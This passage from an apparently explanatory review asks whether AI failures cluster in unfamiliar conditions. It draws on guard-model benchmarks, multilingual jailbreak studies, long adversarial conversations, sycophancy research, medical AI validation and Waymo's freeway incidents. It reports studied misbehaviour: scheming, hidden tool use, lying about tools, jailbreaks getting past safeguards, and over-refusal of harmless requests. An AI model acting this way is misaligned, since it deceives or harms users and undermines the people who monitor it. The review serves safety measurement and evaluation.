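If guard models fail because their training is too narrow, more varied training should help. To test this, the researchers added the excluded kinds of behavior back into the training data. Adding one kind and testing on another could mislead, since some kinds resemble each other. For example, training on hidden tool use raised recall on lying about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

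The last two columns of the table therefore compare two arrangements. In one, each of six guard models was trained on one extra kind, and a conversation counted as caught if any of them flagged it. In the other, a single guard model was trained on all six kinds. Both arrangements could benefit from similarities between kinds, but only the single model could learn something general from the variety. The single model did much better on scheming and hidden use of tools, about the same on flattery, and worse on jailbreaks. The comparison slightly favours the group of six, because their combined false-alarm rate could reach 6% on familiar safe conversations.

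The improvement on scheming appeared in all six base models tested, but the improvement on hidden tool use did not. With the largest Qwen2.5 model, recall on hidden tool use was 3.9% for the group and 0.5% for the single model. More variety in training therefore helps with some new kinds of misbehaviour, but developers can't rely on it.

### Misspelled questions and improbable answers

Typos are a simpler way to make an input unusual. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports the effect of adding typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. With typos in 5% of words, the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%. Its error rate therefore rose by about 55%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 82.10% to 74.85%, and Llama 3.1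 8B's fell from 66.7% to 51.01%.

This supports the frequency claim for capability, but a wrong exam answer is not a safety failure. Scores also didn't fall in proportion to how unusual the text was. Typos in 5% of words lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 7.3 percentage points, and raising the share to 75% lowered it by only 6.1 more.

The same study also examined the models' internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Both typos and jailbreak prompts activated more components than normal text did. This fits the idea that jailbreaks work partly because they are unfamiliar, but it doesn't prove that the extra activity caused the unsafe replies.

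Earlier experiments showed that an improbable answer can reduce accuracy more than an improbable input. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks whose right answers were completely determined, so probability should not have mattered. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't. The probability of the input had a smaller effect when GPT-4 encoded sentences in the cipher, with 21% accuracy on likely sentences and 11% on unlikely ones.

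The researchers attributed these effects to pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting likely text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues then tested o1, an early OpenAI model with additional training in reasoning. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. Rare versions of tasks had become much less of a problem. For instance, o1 sorted an easy list into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into alphabetical order, but it still did better at alphabetical order when every word began with the same letter.

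GPT-4 and o1 are old models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the distinction between unusual inputs and unusual outputs still matters for testing. If the same effect applies to safety, an ordinary request could be risky when the safe reply is one the model would rarely write. This is a conjecture, since neither study measured safety.

### Less common languages

Language allows a more direct test of the frequency claim for safety, because researchers can give a model the same harmful request in several languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach on low-resource languages (those with little text available for training). Translating unsafe English prompts into these languages raised the rate at which the prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. *LLM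 Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that models remain more vulnerable in such languages, but it relies partly on results from 2023 and 2024.

Several newer experiments found a smaller gap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, gave no unsafe replies to 75 prompts in English, but 35 unsafe replies to 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. With only 75 English prompts, the true English rate could still be as high as about 4%. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. Government institutes ran the tests and had native speakers check the replies. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English,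 with results within about 10–15% of the English ones. They were also weaker in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese, which have plenty of training text. The analysis used a single run for each language.

Some tests still find a wide gap between English and other languages. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark in West African languages, gives two ranges for the share of harmful requests that get through, 35–55% and 45–65%, whereas refusal rates in English are high. The latest Qwen and GPT-OSS models show almost no gap in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), giving unsafe help in about 1% of cases or fewer in every part of the main test. A rare language is therefore not enough to cause failure, and results in English don't reliably predict results in other languages.

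A model that gives few unsafe replies may also refuse many harmless requests. In the same study, GPT-OSS-20B refused 32–45% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, whereas Qwen3.5-27B had a low rate of unsafe replies on one of the two tests without refusing so many harmless requests. Whether a model fails more often in an unfamiliar language therefore depends partly on whether needless refusals count as failures.

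Models sometimes appear more cautious in a foreign language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,235 tasks related to national security and public safety, varying the language (English or Korean) separately from the setting, for instance by replacing an American military site with a Korean one. Across the models, replies to the Korean prompts were less harmful. When the researchers removed the jailbreak techniques and asked for the harmful information directly, the effect became small for closed models and reversed for open ones. Part of the apparent safety in Korean therefore came from jailbreaks that worked less well in translation. Korean isn't a low-resource language, so the result doesn't show what would happen in Yoruba or Twi.

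A model may also appear safe because it doesn't understand the question. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared attacks in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. For most models, attacks succeeded more often in the Nigerian languages than in English. The largest increase was 23 percentage points, for GPT-4o mini in Yoruba. But most models understood Yoruba poorly, which kept the success rate down. If a later version understands the language better without learning to refuse in it, its failure rate could rise.

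*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points to a possible mechanism. The researchers identified the internal signal that accompanies refusal in English and looked for it when the same models read harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most model-language pairs, less than 10% of the signal remained, although the models represented translated prompts and culturally adapted ones very similarly. This suggests that a model can represent what a request is about without connecting it to refusal. The weaker signal doesn't show how often the models failed to refuse, since a model might refuse by other means.

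The tools that measure safety have the same weakness. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* used one program to translate the prompts and a small guard model to judge the replies, so the judge may have wrongly flagged some of the 9.3% and missed some unsafe replies. Sabadin and colleagues tested five moderation systems, including two current multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers, so inputs that are hard for a safety system can still be common in use.

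### Long conversations

A conversation can also become unusual because of its length. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models on two harmful requests, one about specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the harmful goal, and a guard model labelled every reply. The study counts messages from both sides, so its "depth 101" is the assistant's 51st reply. The table gives the percentage of safe replies, first for the medical request and then for the weapons request.

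| Model | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90 / 100 | 46 / 55 | 28 / 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100 / 100 | 43 / 61 | 22 / 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85 / 100 | 38 / 52 | 15 / 36 |

For the longest conversations, the researchers sampled 2,500 for each model and request. The decline is large and consistent, but it doesn't show that length was the cause. In every row, more than half of the fall came within the first six replies, before the conversation was especially long. Persistent pressure from the user would explain this at least as well. An experiment could separate the two explanations by putting the harmful request at the end of a long, harmless conversation.

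The guard model tended to rate the user's messages as safer later in the conversations, while the assistant's replies became less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions remain in the conversation and encourage further ones. They also warn that an innocent-looking message may still serve the harmful goal indirectly, which a guard model could miss.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of conversation length depends on the model. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) measured the accuracy of answers to yes-or-no questions in conversations of different lengths. When the context was misleading, the Qwen2.5 model became less accurate as the conversation grew and answered "I don't know" less often. A DeepSeek model's accuracy did not change, and it answered "I don't know" more often. In Murray and colleagues' experiment with Tülu 3, one error became rarer when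 unrelated exchanges came before the question. These two studies concern truthfulness, so they don't contradict the results on harmful requests, but they are evidence against a general rule that longer conversations are less reliable.

Counting by conversation rather than by reply can also exaggerate the effect of length. Suppose every reply has a 2% chance of being unsafe, regardless of the other replies or the length of the conversation. About 64% of conversations with 51 replies would then contain at least one unsafe reply, compared with 2% of those with a single reply, even though no reply in the longer conversations was riskier. Salmani and Lewis avoided this problem by giving a separate rate for each position in the conversation.

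### When familiar performance predicts unfamiliar performance

If unfamiliar conditions were wholly unpredictable, a good score on ordinary tests would reveal nothing about them. Image classifiers provide strong evidence against that. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on data like its training data and on shifted data, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from new cameras. On many of these shifts, the accuracy A on familiar data almost determined the accuracy A′ on shifted data:

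Φ⁻¹(A′) ≈ aΦ⁻¹(A) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and a and b are constants for each shift. Applying Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On one remake of a standard image test, the formula explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Changing model size, training length or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not away from it.

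Such a line can arise in a simple theoretical setting. Suppose the examples of two classes form round clouds of points, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves them in a random direction. When there are many features, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to the boundary, so this movement has little effect on accuracy, whichever classifier one tests. The slope a is then α/γ, and b is close to zero.

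The result is often cited as reassurance because improving a model on familiar data also improves it on shifted data. Accuracy on the shifted data was still usually lower, which is consistent with the frequency claim. The result also implies that errors can become more concentrated in shifted data as models improve. The table assumes a slope of 0.7 (the value Miller and colleagues used in a simulation), b = 0, and one unfamiliar case in five.

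| Accuracy on familiar cases | Accuracy on unfamiliar cases | Ratio of error rates | Unfamiliar cases' share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 1.8 | 32% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 99% | 94.8% | 5.2 | 56% |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 15 | 79% |

Both kinds of error become rarer down the table, but errors in familiar conditions disappear faster. In this example, the claim that most failures happen in unfamiliar conditions is false for a mediocre model and true for a very good one. Nobody has shown that safety failures in language models follow such a line, so this is only an illustration.

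Miller and colleagues also found shifts without a clear line. In one test, models looked for tumours in tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, to 95% at the new one. Adding random noise to images also weakened the relationship, and the line explained only 44% of the variation. When the researchers gave the noise the same pattern of correlations as the images, the line explained 93%. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models to a different line.

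In the theory, the line also requires the shift to be independent of the particular model. An adversary who knows the model can choose the most damaging shift, and models with equal accuracy on familiar data may then perform very differently. Jailbreaks are of this type because attackers look for whatever works. Good performance on ordinary requests is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will handle deliberate attacks than of how it will handle ordinary requests from a different group of users.

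The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can even be negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was misleadingly correlated with the type of object, and corrupted many of the labels. Among models that had memorised the corrupted training set perfectly, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data. The correlation was positive when the labels were correct or when training stopped before the models had memorised everything.

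A model can memorise wrong labels only by using features unrelated to the task. These features do little harm while the data stays the same, but they cause errors when it shifts. In a simpler experiment, Sanyal and colleagues found that when some labels were wrong, more training data made this problem worse because there were also more wrong labels to memorise. Developers who use tests on familiar data to predict performance on unfamiliar data therefore need to know how accurate the training labels are.

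### Why unusual test cases don't reveal the share of failures

The share of failures that happen in unusual conditions depends on three numbers: the failure rate in unusual cases, the failure rate in ordinary cases, and the proportion of cases in use that are unusual. A test set of unusual cases measures only the first. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that 18.7% of 60,000 replies from ten models were unsafe when the prompts were in 12 South Asian languages. That figure alone doesn't even show that the models do worse in these languages than in English.

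MOOD supplies two of the three, since it includes familiar unsafe conversations for comparison. Its test sets contain 784 of these and 10,235 of the new kinds. At the recall in the first table, the guard model misses about 72 of the familiar conversations and 7,200 of the new kinds, so the new kinds make up 99% of its misses. But this percentage depends on how many conversations of each type the researchers included, and MOOD doesn't show how common each type is in use. If only 1% of the unsafe conversations in use were of the new kinds, they would account for about 7% of the misses. If about 12% were, they would account for half.

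The same calculation gives a higher threshold for the typo experiment. GPT-5-thinking-nano made errors about 1.55 times as often on the misspelled questions, so these would account for most of its errors only if they made up more than 39% of all questions.

Only data on real use can supply the missing proportion. Requests that are both unusual and harmful pose a further difficulty, because Salmani and Lewis's simulated user never gave up. Their results apply to real users who are just as persistent, but don't show how many there are. Such users may be rare or, on some services, fairly common.

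### Failures in ordinary use

Some failures occur on ordinary inputs. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that claim human experiences, flatter users or present themselves as a substitute for other people. They searched a public collection of 3.2 million messages to ChatGPT for casual English conversation that had drawn such replies, and obtained 322 real opening messages, almost half of them small talk. They used language models to rewrite other messages into 647 more. For each of the 969 messages, they listed the rules that a reply might break, for a total of 3,147 checks.

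The 26 models tested included some released in September 2026. Grok-4.7 broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6-Astra in 19.2% and Claude-Opus-5.5 in 28.6%. Across all the models, the two most common failures, each at 63%, were failing to make clear that the user was talking to an AI, and offering to replace human relationships. Flattery followed at 54%. The best models had similar failure rates on the real messages alone, at 14.6% for Grok-4.7 and 18.2% for GPT-6-Astra. Giving one model more time to reason made no difference, so the failures don't seem to come from the difficulty of the questions.

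These percentages show that current models fail on real messages about everyday subjects. They are not failure rates in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only messages that had already led some model to break a rule. They also can't be used to test the frequency claim, because there is no unfamiliar group for comparison. Not everyone would count all of these as safety failures, since Huang and colleagues describe a violation as behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not as proof of harm to a user.

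They also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply had been acceptable and a later one had not. Grok-4.7 broke at least one rule in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of single messages. The other models tested on both also did worse on conversations. Conversations give a model several chances to fail, which explains part of the increase. Even so, five turns is an ordinary length, so failures can develop without a very long conversation.

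The best-known failure of this sort in a deployed product is the sycophancy of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI published an account of how the model had become too ready to flatter users and agree with them. Huang and colleagues call this a regression because the model had got worse. Sycophancy can occur whenever a user shares a plan or an opinion, so the failure didn't depend on unusual questions. A single incident can't establish where most failures occur, but this one shows that a change in the model can cause failures on ordinary requests.

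Extreme sycophancy is also one of the seven new kinds of misbehaviour in MOOD, where the guard model, used alone, missed half of it. The prompts in that test set came from the same collection as the guard model's training data, so misbehaviour can be unfamiliar to a guard model even when the requests that lead to it are ordinary.

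## What hospitals and driverless cars show

Most of the evidence so far comes from test sets that researchers built. In medicine and driving, researchers can also compare a system's test results with its performance in real use.

### Testing at another hospital

Medical researchers call a test at a hospital that supplied no training data "external validation". An internal test uses new patients from the same hospitals as the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues compared the two in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing.

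The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both combined | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
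| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on X-rays from NIH or Mount Sinai alone did worse at the other hospital, but their scores in Indiana were not clearly lower than their internal ones. The network trained on both had the largest apparent drop, from 0.931 on the two hospitals' X-rays together to 0.815 in Indiana, but the 0.931 overstated its skill. When the researchers tested it on each hospital separately, it scored only 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, so it did at least as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

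The combined test was easy because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data but only 20% of the other X-rays. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily use this shortcut. When Zech and colleagues trained one to recognise the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, partly because of the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

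To find out whether the shortcut did any harm, the researchers made training sets of equal size in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia and only the split between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. An evaluator with only the internal results would have chosen the network that did worse elsewhere. (The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.)

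### A sepsis model in use at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

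Unfamiliar patients and a different way of measuring performance both contributed to the gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a stricter definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. This is partly a concept shift, because the same patient could count as a case under one definition and not the other. An external validation can therefore give a worse result because the evaluator is measuring something different.

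Results also varied between later tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that this model's AUC in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Conditions can change within a single hospital too. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan turned off the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained of too many alerts. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but the complaints alone don't show this, because even correct alerts are disruptive when staff are overstretched.

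Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can fine-tune, or adjust, on records of its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems after it came into use.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
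|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four health systems. Each system had fine-tuned the model on its own records, so the test used later patients in familiar hospitals and was not strictly an external validation. Performance still varied a good deal. The alert threshold of 37 that suited Emory would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan, which needed a threshold of 14.

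Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when it develops during a complicated hospital stay. If so, the model scored lower in Michigan and Oregon because the cases there were harder, and those cases may still have resembled its training data.

The figures also leave out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable without one. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of the total. An evaluator who excludes inputs a system can't handle should report how many there were.

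### Mammography in ordinary screening

A Swedish trial had a better result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers 105,934 women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

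The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The 12% reduction could be due to chance, but the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the confidence interval rules out a larger one. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result. In interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

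The trial is strong evidence that a medical AI system can work well in routine use. It compared the whole procedure, including the radiologists, with the one it would replace, and that comparison matters more to patients than the AUC of the software alone. The developers had also trained and tested the system on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, so fewer types of patient and machine may have been unfamiliar to it. But all four screening sites were in Sweden and used one type of mammography device, and the radiologists were fairly experienced. The overall results also don't show how the system did on unusual mammograms.

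### The conditions in which a driverless car may drive

Developers of driverless cars list the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as the area, road types, speeds, weather and time of day. Engineers call this list the operational design domain. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had included freeways in only five of its operating areas before November 2026, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

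The list makes testing more manageable, but even in a permitted place, the car can encounter a scene that is rare or absent in the training data. For example, the list may include freeways on dry afternoons, but a road crew may have closed two lanes.

Developers look for such problems with scenario-based testing. They choose a situation, such as a car pulling out of a side road, and vary quantities like the speeds of both cars and the distance between them. They run the driving software through many combinations of these values in simulation and test some of them on a closed track. Simulation lets them study a dangerous situation thousands of times without waiting for it to happen on the road.

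Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

Past crashes are a good source of scenarios in which people fail, but they include few that people handle easily and software doesn't, because those seldom lead to a crash when a human is driving. Like any purpose-built test set, a catalogue of scenarios also can't give an overall failure rate by itself.

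### A good average and a cluster of failures

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's own analysis, they were in 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% lower. The figures count every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The human figure includes an estimate of injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, so it is less certain than Waymo's.

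On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. In another incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's finding of "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. It pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101.

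The company already knew about the problem. In June it had recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Testing and experience on the road can reveal a failure in an unusual scene long before anyone fixes it.

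These failures are consistent with the 82% figure. The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because Waymo had too few freeway miles to analyse, and the failures that led to the ban happened on freeways. The comparison also counts only crashes, so a car that drives through a line of cones and stops without hitting anything doesn't affect the figure.

*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall filing lists 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Even if the average had included freeways and each entry had caused an injury crash, it would hardly have changed. The total number of injury crashes would have risen from about 182 to 193, and the reduction would have been 81% instead of 82%.

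An average over all miles can hide a very high failure rate in a rare scene. Suppose one mile in 100,000 passes through a construction closure, and the cars have injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate. In 271.3 million miles, they would drive about 2,700 miles through closures and have about one injury crash there.

The Waymo record fits the claim that failures are more common in unfamiliar conditions, but doesn't prove it. That would require knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, how many they entered, and how many were in the training data.

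Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 182, were front-to-rear collisions, an everyday type of crash. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was also smaller for these collisions (48%) than at intersections (96%). If failures are defined as injury crashes, the record doesn't support the claim that most failures happen in unfamiliar conditions. But the other driver may have been at fault in many of the front-to-rear collisions, so the 88 crashes are not a count of software failures.

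### What carries over to language models

External validation carries over most directly to language models. A company that adds a language model to its service can test the model on its own users' requests, with its own definition of failure, before relying on the developer's results. The sepsis studies are a reason to choose alert thresholds locally and to repeat the test when the users or the model change. If a guard model's score works like the sepsis score, a threshold that catches most unsafe conversations in one service may miss many in another.

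Combined test results can mislead, as they did in the pneumonia study. If nearly all the unsafe conversations in a test set come from one source and nearly all the safe ones from another, a guard model can score well by recognising the source. Testing it on each source separately would expose this.

The lesson about averages also applies here, so developers should report results for important settings separately. Waymo's cars all share driving software, which helps explain how three of them could enter the same closure. A popular language model handles far more cases at once, so a single new condition, such as a change to a widely used tool, could cause thousands of failures in a day.

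Safety is easier to measure for driverless cars than for chatbots. US regulators require driverless-car companies to report crashes, including minor ones, while harmful chatbot replies often go unreported. Miles are a natural measure of how much the cars have driven, but the number of conversations is a poor measure of chatbot use because one conversation may be 100 times as long as another. Police crash records also provide a benchmark for human drivers, and no similar database exists for harmful advice from humans. Even so, Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles for a statistically reliable comparison of fatal crashes alone.

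The biggest difference is that a general assistant has no similarly narrow list of permitted conditions. Its developer may prohibit some uses, but users can still raise almost any subject, in many languages and at great length, and add documents or tools that the developer has never seen. Prohibiting some uses also doesn't show that the model is safe in the others. California could take freeways off Waymo's list because it is clear where a freeway begins. A developer that finds its assistant unreliable in emotionally charged conversations has no such boundary to enforce, because an ordinary conversation can become emotionally charged gradually.

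Waymo's cars can also ask a human for advice in an uncommon situation. An AI agent can do the same, but both first have to recognise that they need help.

More specialised products can have something close to an operational design domain. A company might limit a refund agent to two tools and payouts of at most £50, and require it to hand over to a person after 20 messages. Ordinary software can enforce all of these limits. A rule against medical advice is harder to enforce because a classifier has to recognise such advice. The classifier may fail on unfamiliar examples, as Feng and colleagues' guard models often did.

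## Checking that a test is unfamiliar to the model

How well someone can check that a test is unfamiliar to a model depends largely on their access to the model and its training data. A developer can decide what goes into the training data, whereas an outside evaluator may only be able to run the finished model. The methods below start with the one that needs the most access.

### Leaving a failure out of training

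An evaluator who controls training can exclude one kind of failure from the training data and then test the model on it. Feng and colleagues built MOOD, their benchmark for guard models, this way. Restricting the training set keeps the test from going out of date. If they had instead invented failures that were new to commercial guard models, developers would probably have added those failures to the training data for their next models.

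The exclusion still needs checking, because data collected for one purpose may contain examples of something else. Leakage occurs when training data contains material that a test assumes is new. To look for leakage, Feng and colleagues wrote rules describing each kind of failure and had a language model apply them to samples from the training and test sets. The rule for extreme flattery, for example, requires praise that goes well beyond simple encouragement. The table gives the percentage of conversations that matched each rule.

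| Description | Guard-model training data | Instruction-following data | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the user | 7.8 | 0.0 | 92.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 2.9 | 4.0 | 98.0 |
| Lying about tools | 1.4 | 0.2 | 99.2 |
| Hidden use of tools | 0.7 | 3.6 | 100.0 |
| Insecure code | 0.6 | 1.2 | 99.6 |
| Scheming | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100.0 |
| Extreme flattery | 0.3 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Swahili (harmless) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 100.0 |

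Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judging model. Some of the rules are also broad. One counts a conversation as a jailbreak if the user asks the assistant to act in a make-believe setting, so it also matches harmless role-play.

The matches still amount to about 6,600 conversations, or 7.8% of about 85,000. If one in ten were genuine, the guard model would have trained on about 660 examples of controlling behaviour. It detected this behaviour far better than the other six kinds, as one would expect from leakage. But extreme flattery had the fewest matches and the second-highest recall, so the pattern is weak evidence of leakage.

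Even a small share of training examples that resemble the test can affect the result. In the CoinRun experiments, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to pursue the wrong goal. If an audit finds matches in a few per cent of the training data, someone should therefore read them, remove the genuine ones and retrain the model.

Feng and colleagues also compared the length and reading difficulty of the training and test conversations. The two sets overlapped considerably on both measures, so a detector couldn't pick out the new failures using either one alone.

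An evaluator who controls training can also train two models that differ only in whether their data included examples of the failure, and test both. If only the model trained without the examples misses the failure, unfamiliarity is the likely cause. If both miss it, the failure is hard to detect even when familiar.

The main drawback is that the result applies only to the model in the experiment. A commercial model with a larger training set may have seen many examples of the same failure.

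### Holding out whole datasets

An evaluator with several labelled datasets can leave out one at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out. The usual procedure, cross-validation, instead mixes all the data, splits it at random into, say, five parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Almost every test example then closely resembles some of the training data, because other examples from the same dataset were used for training.

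In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared the two procedures on classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or a tool's output to hijack an agent. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and merged the smallest into a similar one, leaving 17. Each classifier took a language model's internal activity as input. Fomin trained it on 16 of the datasets and tested it on the one left out.

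The table gives the AUC, here the chance that a malicious prompt scores higher than a harmless one.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Six of the datasets came with an official test set, but testing on those sets gave an AUC of 0.997. An official test set does not ensure unfamiliar inputs if it comes from the same source as the training data.

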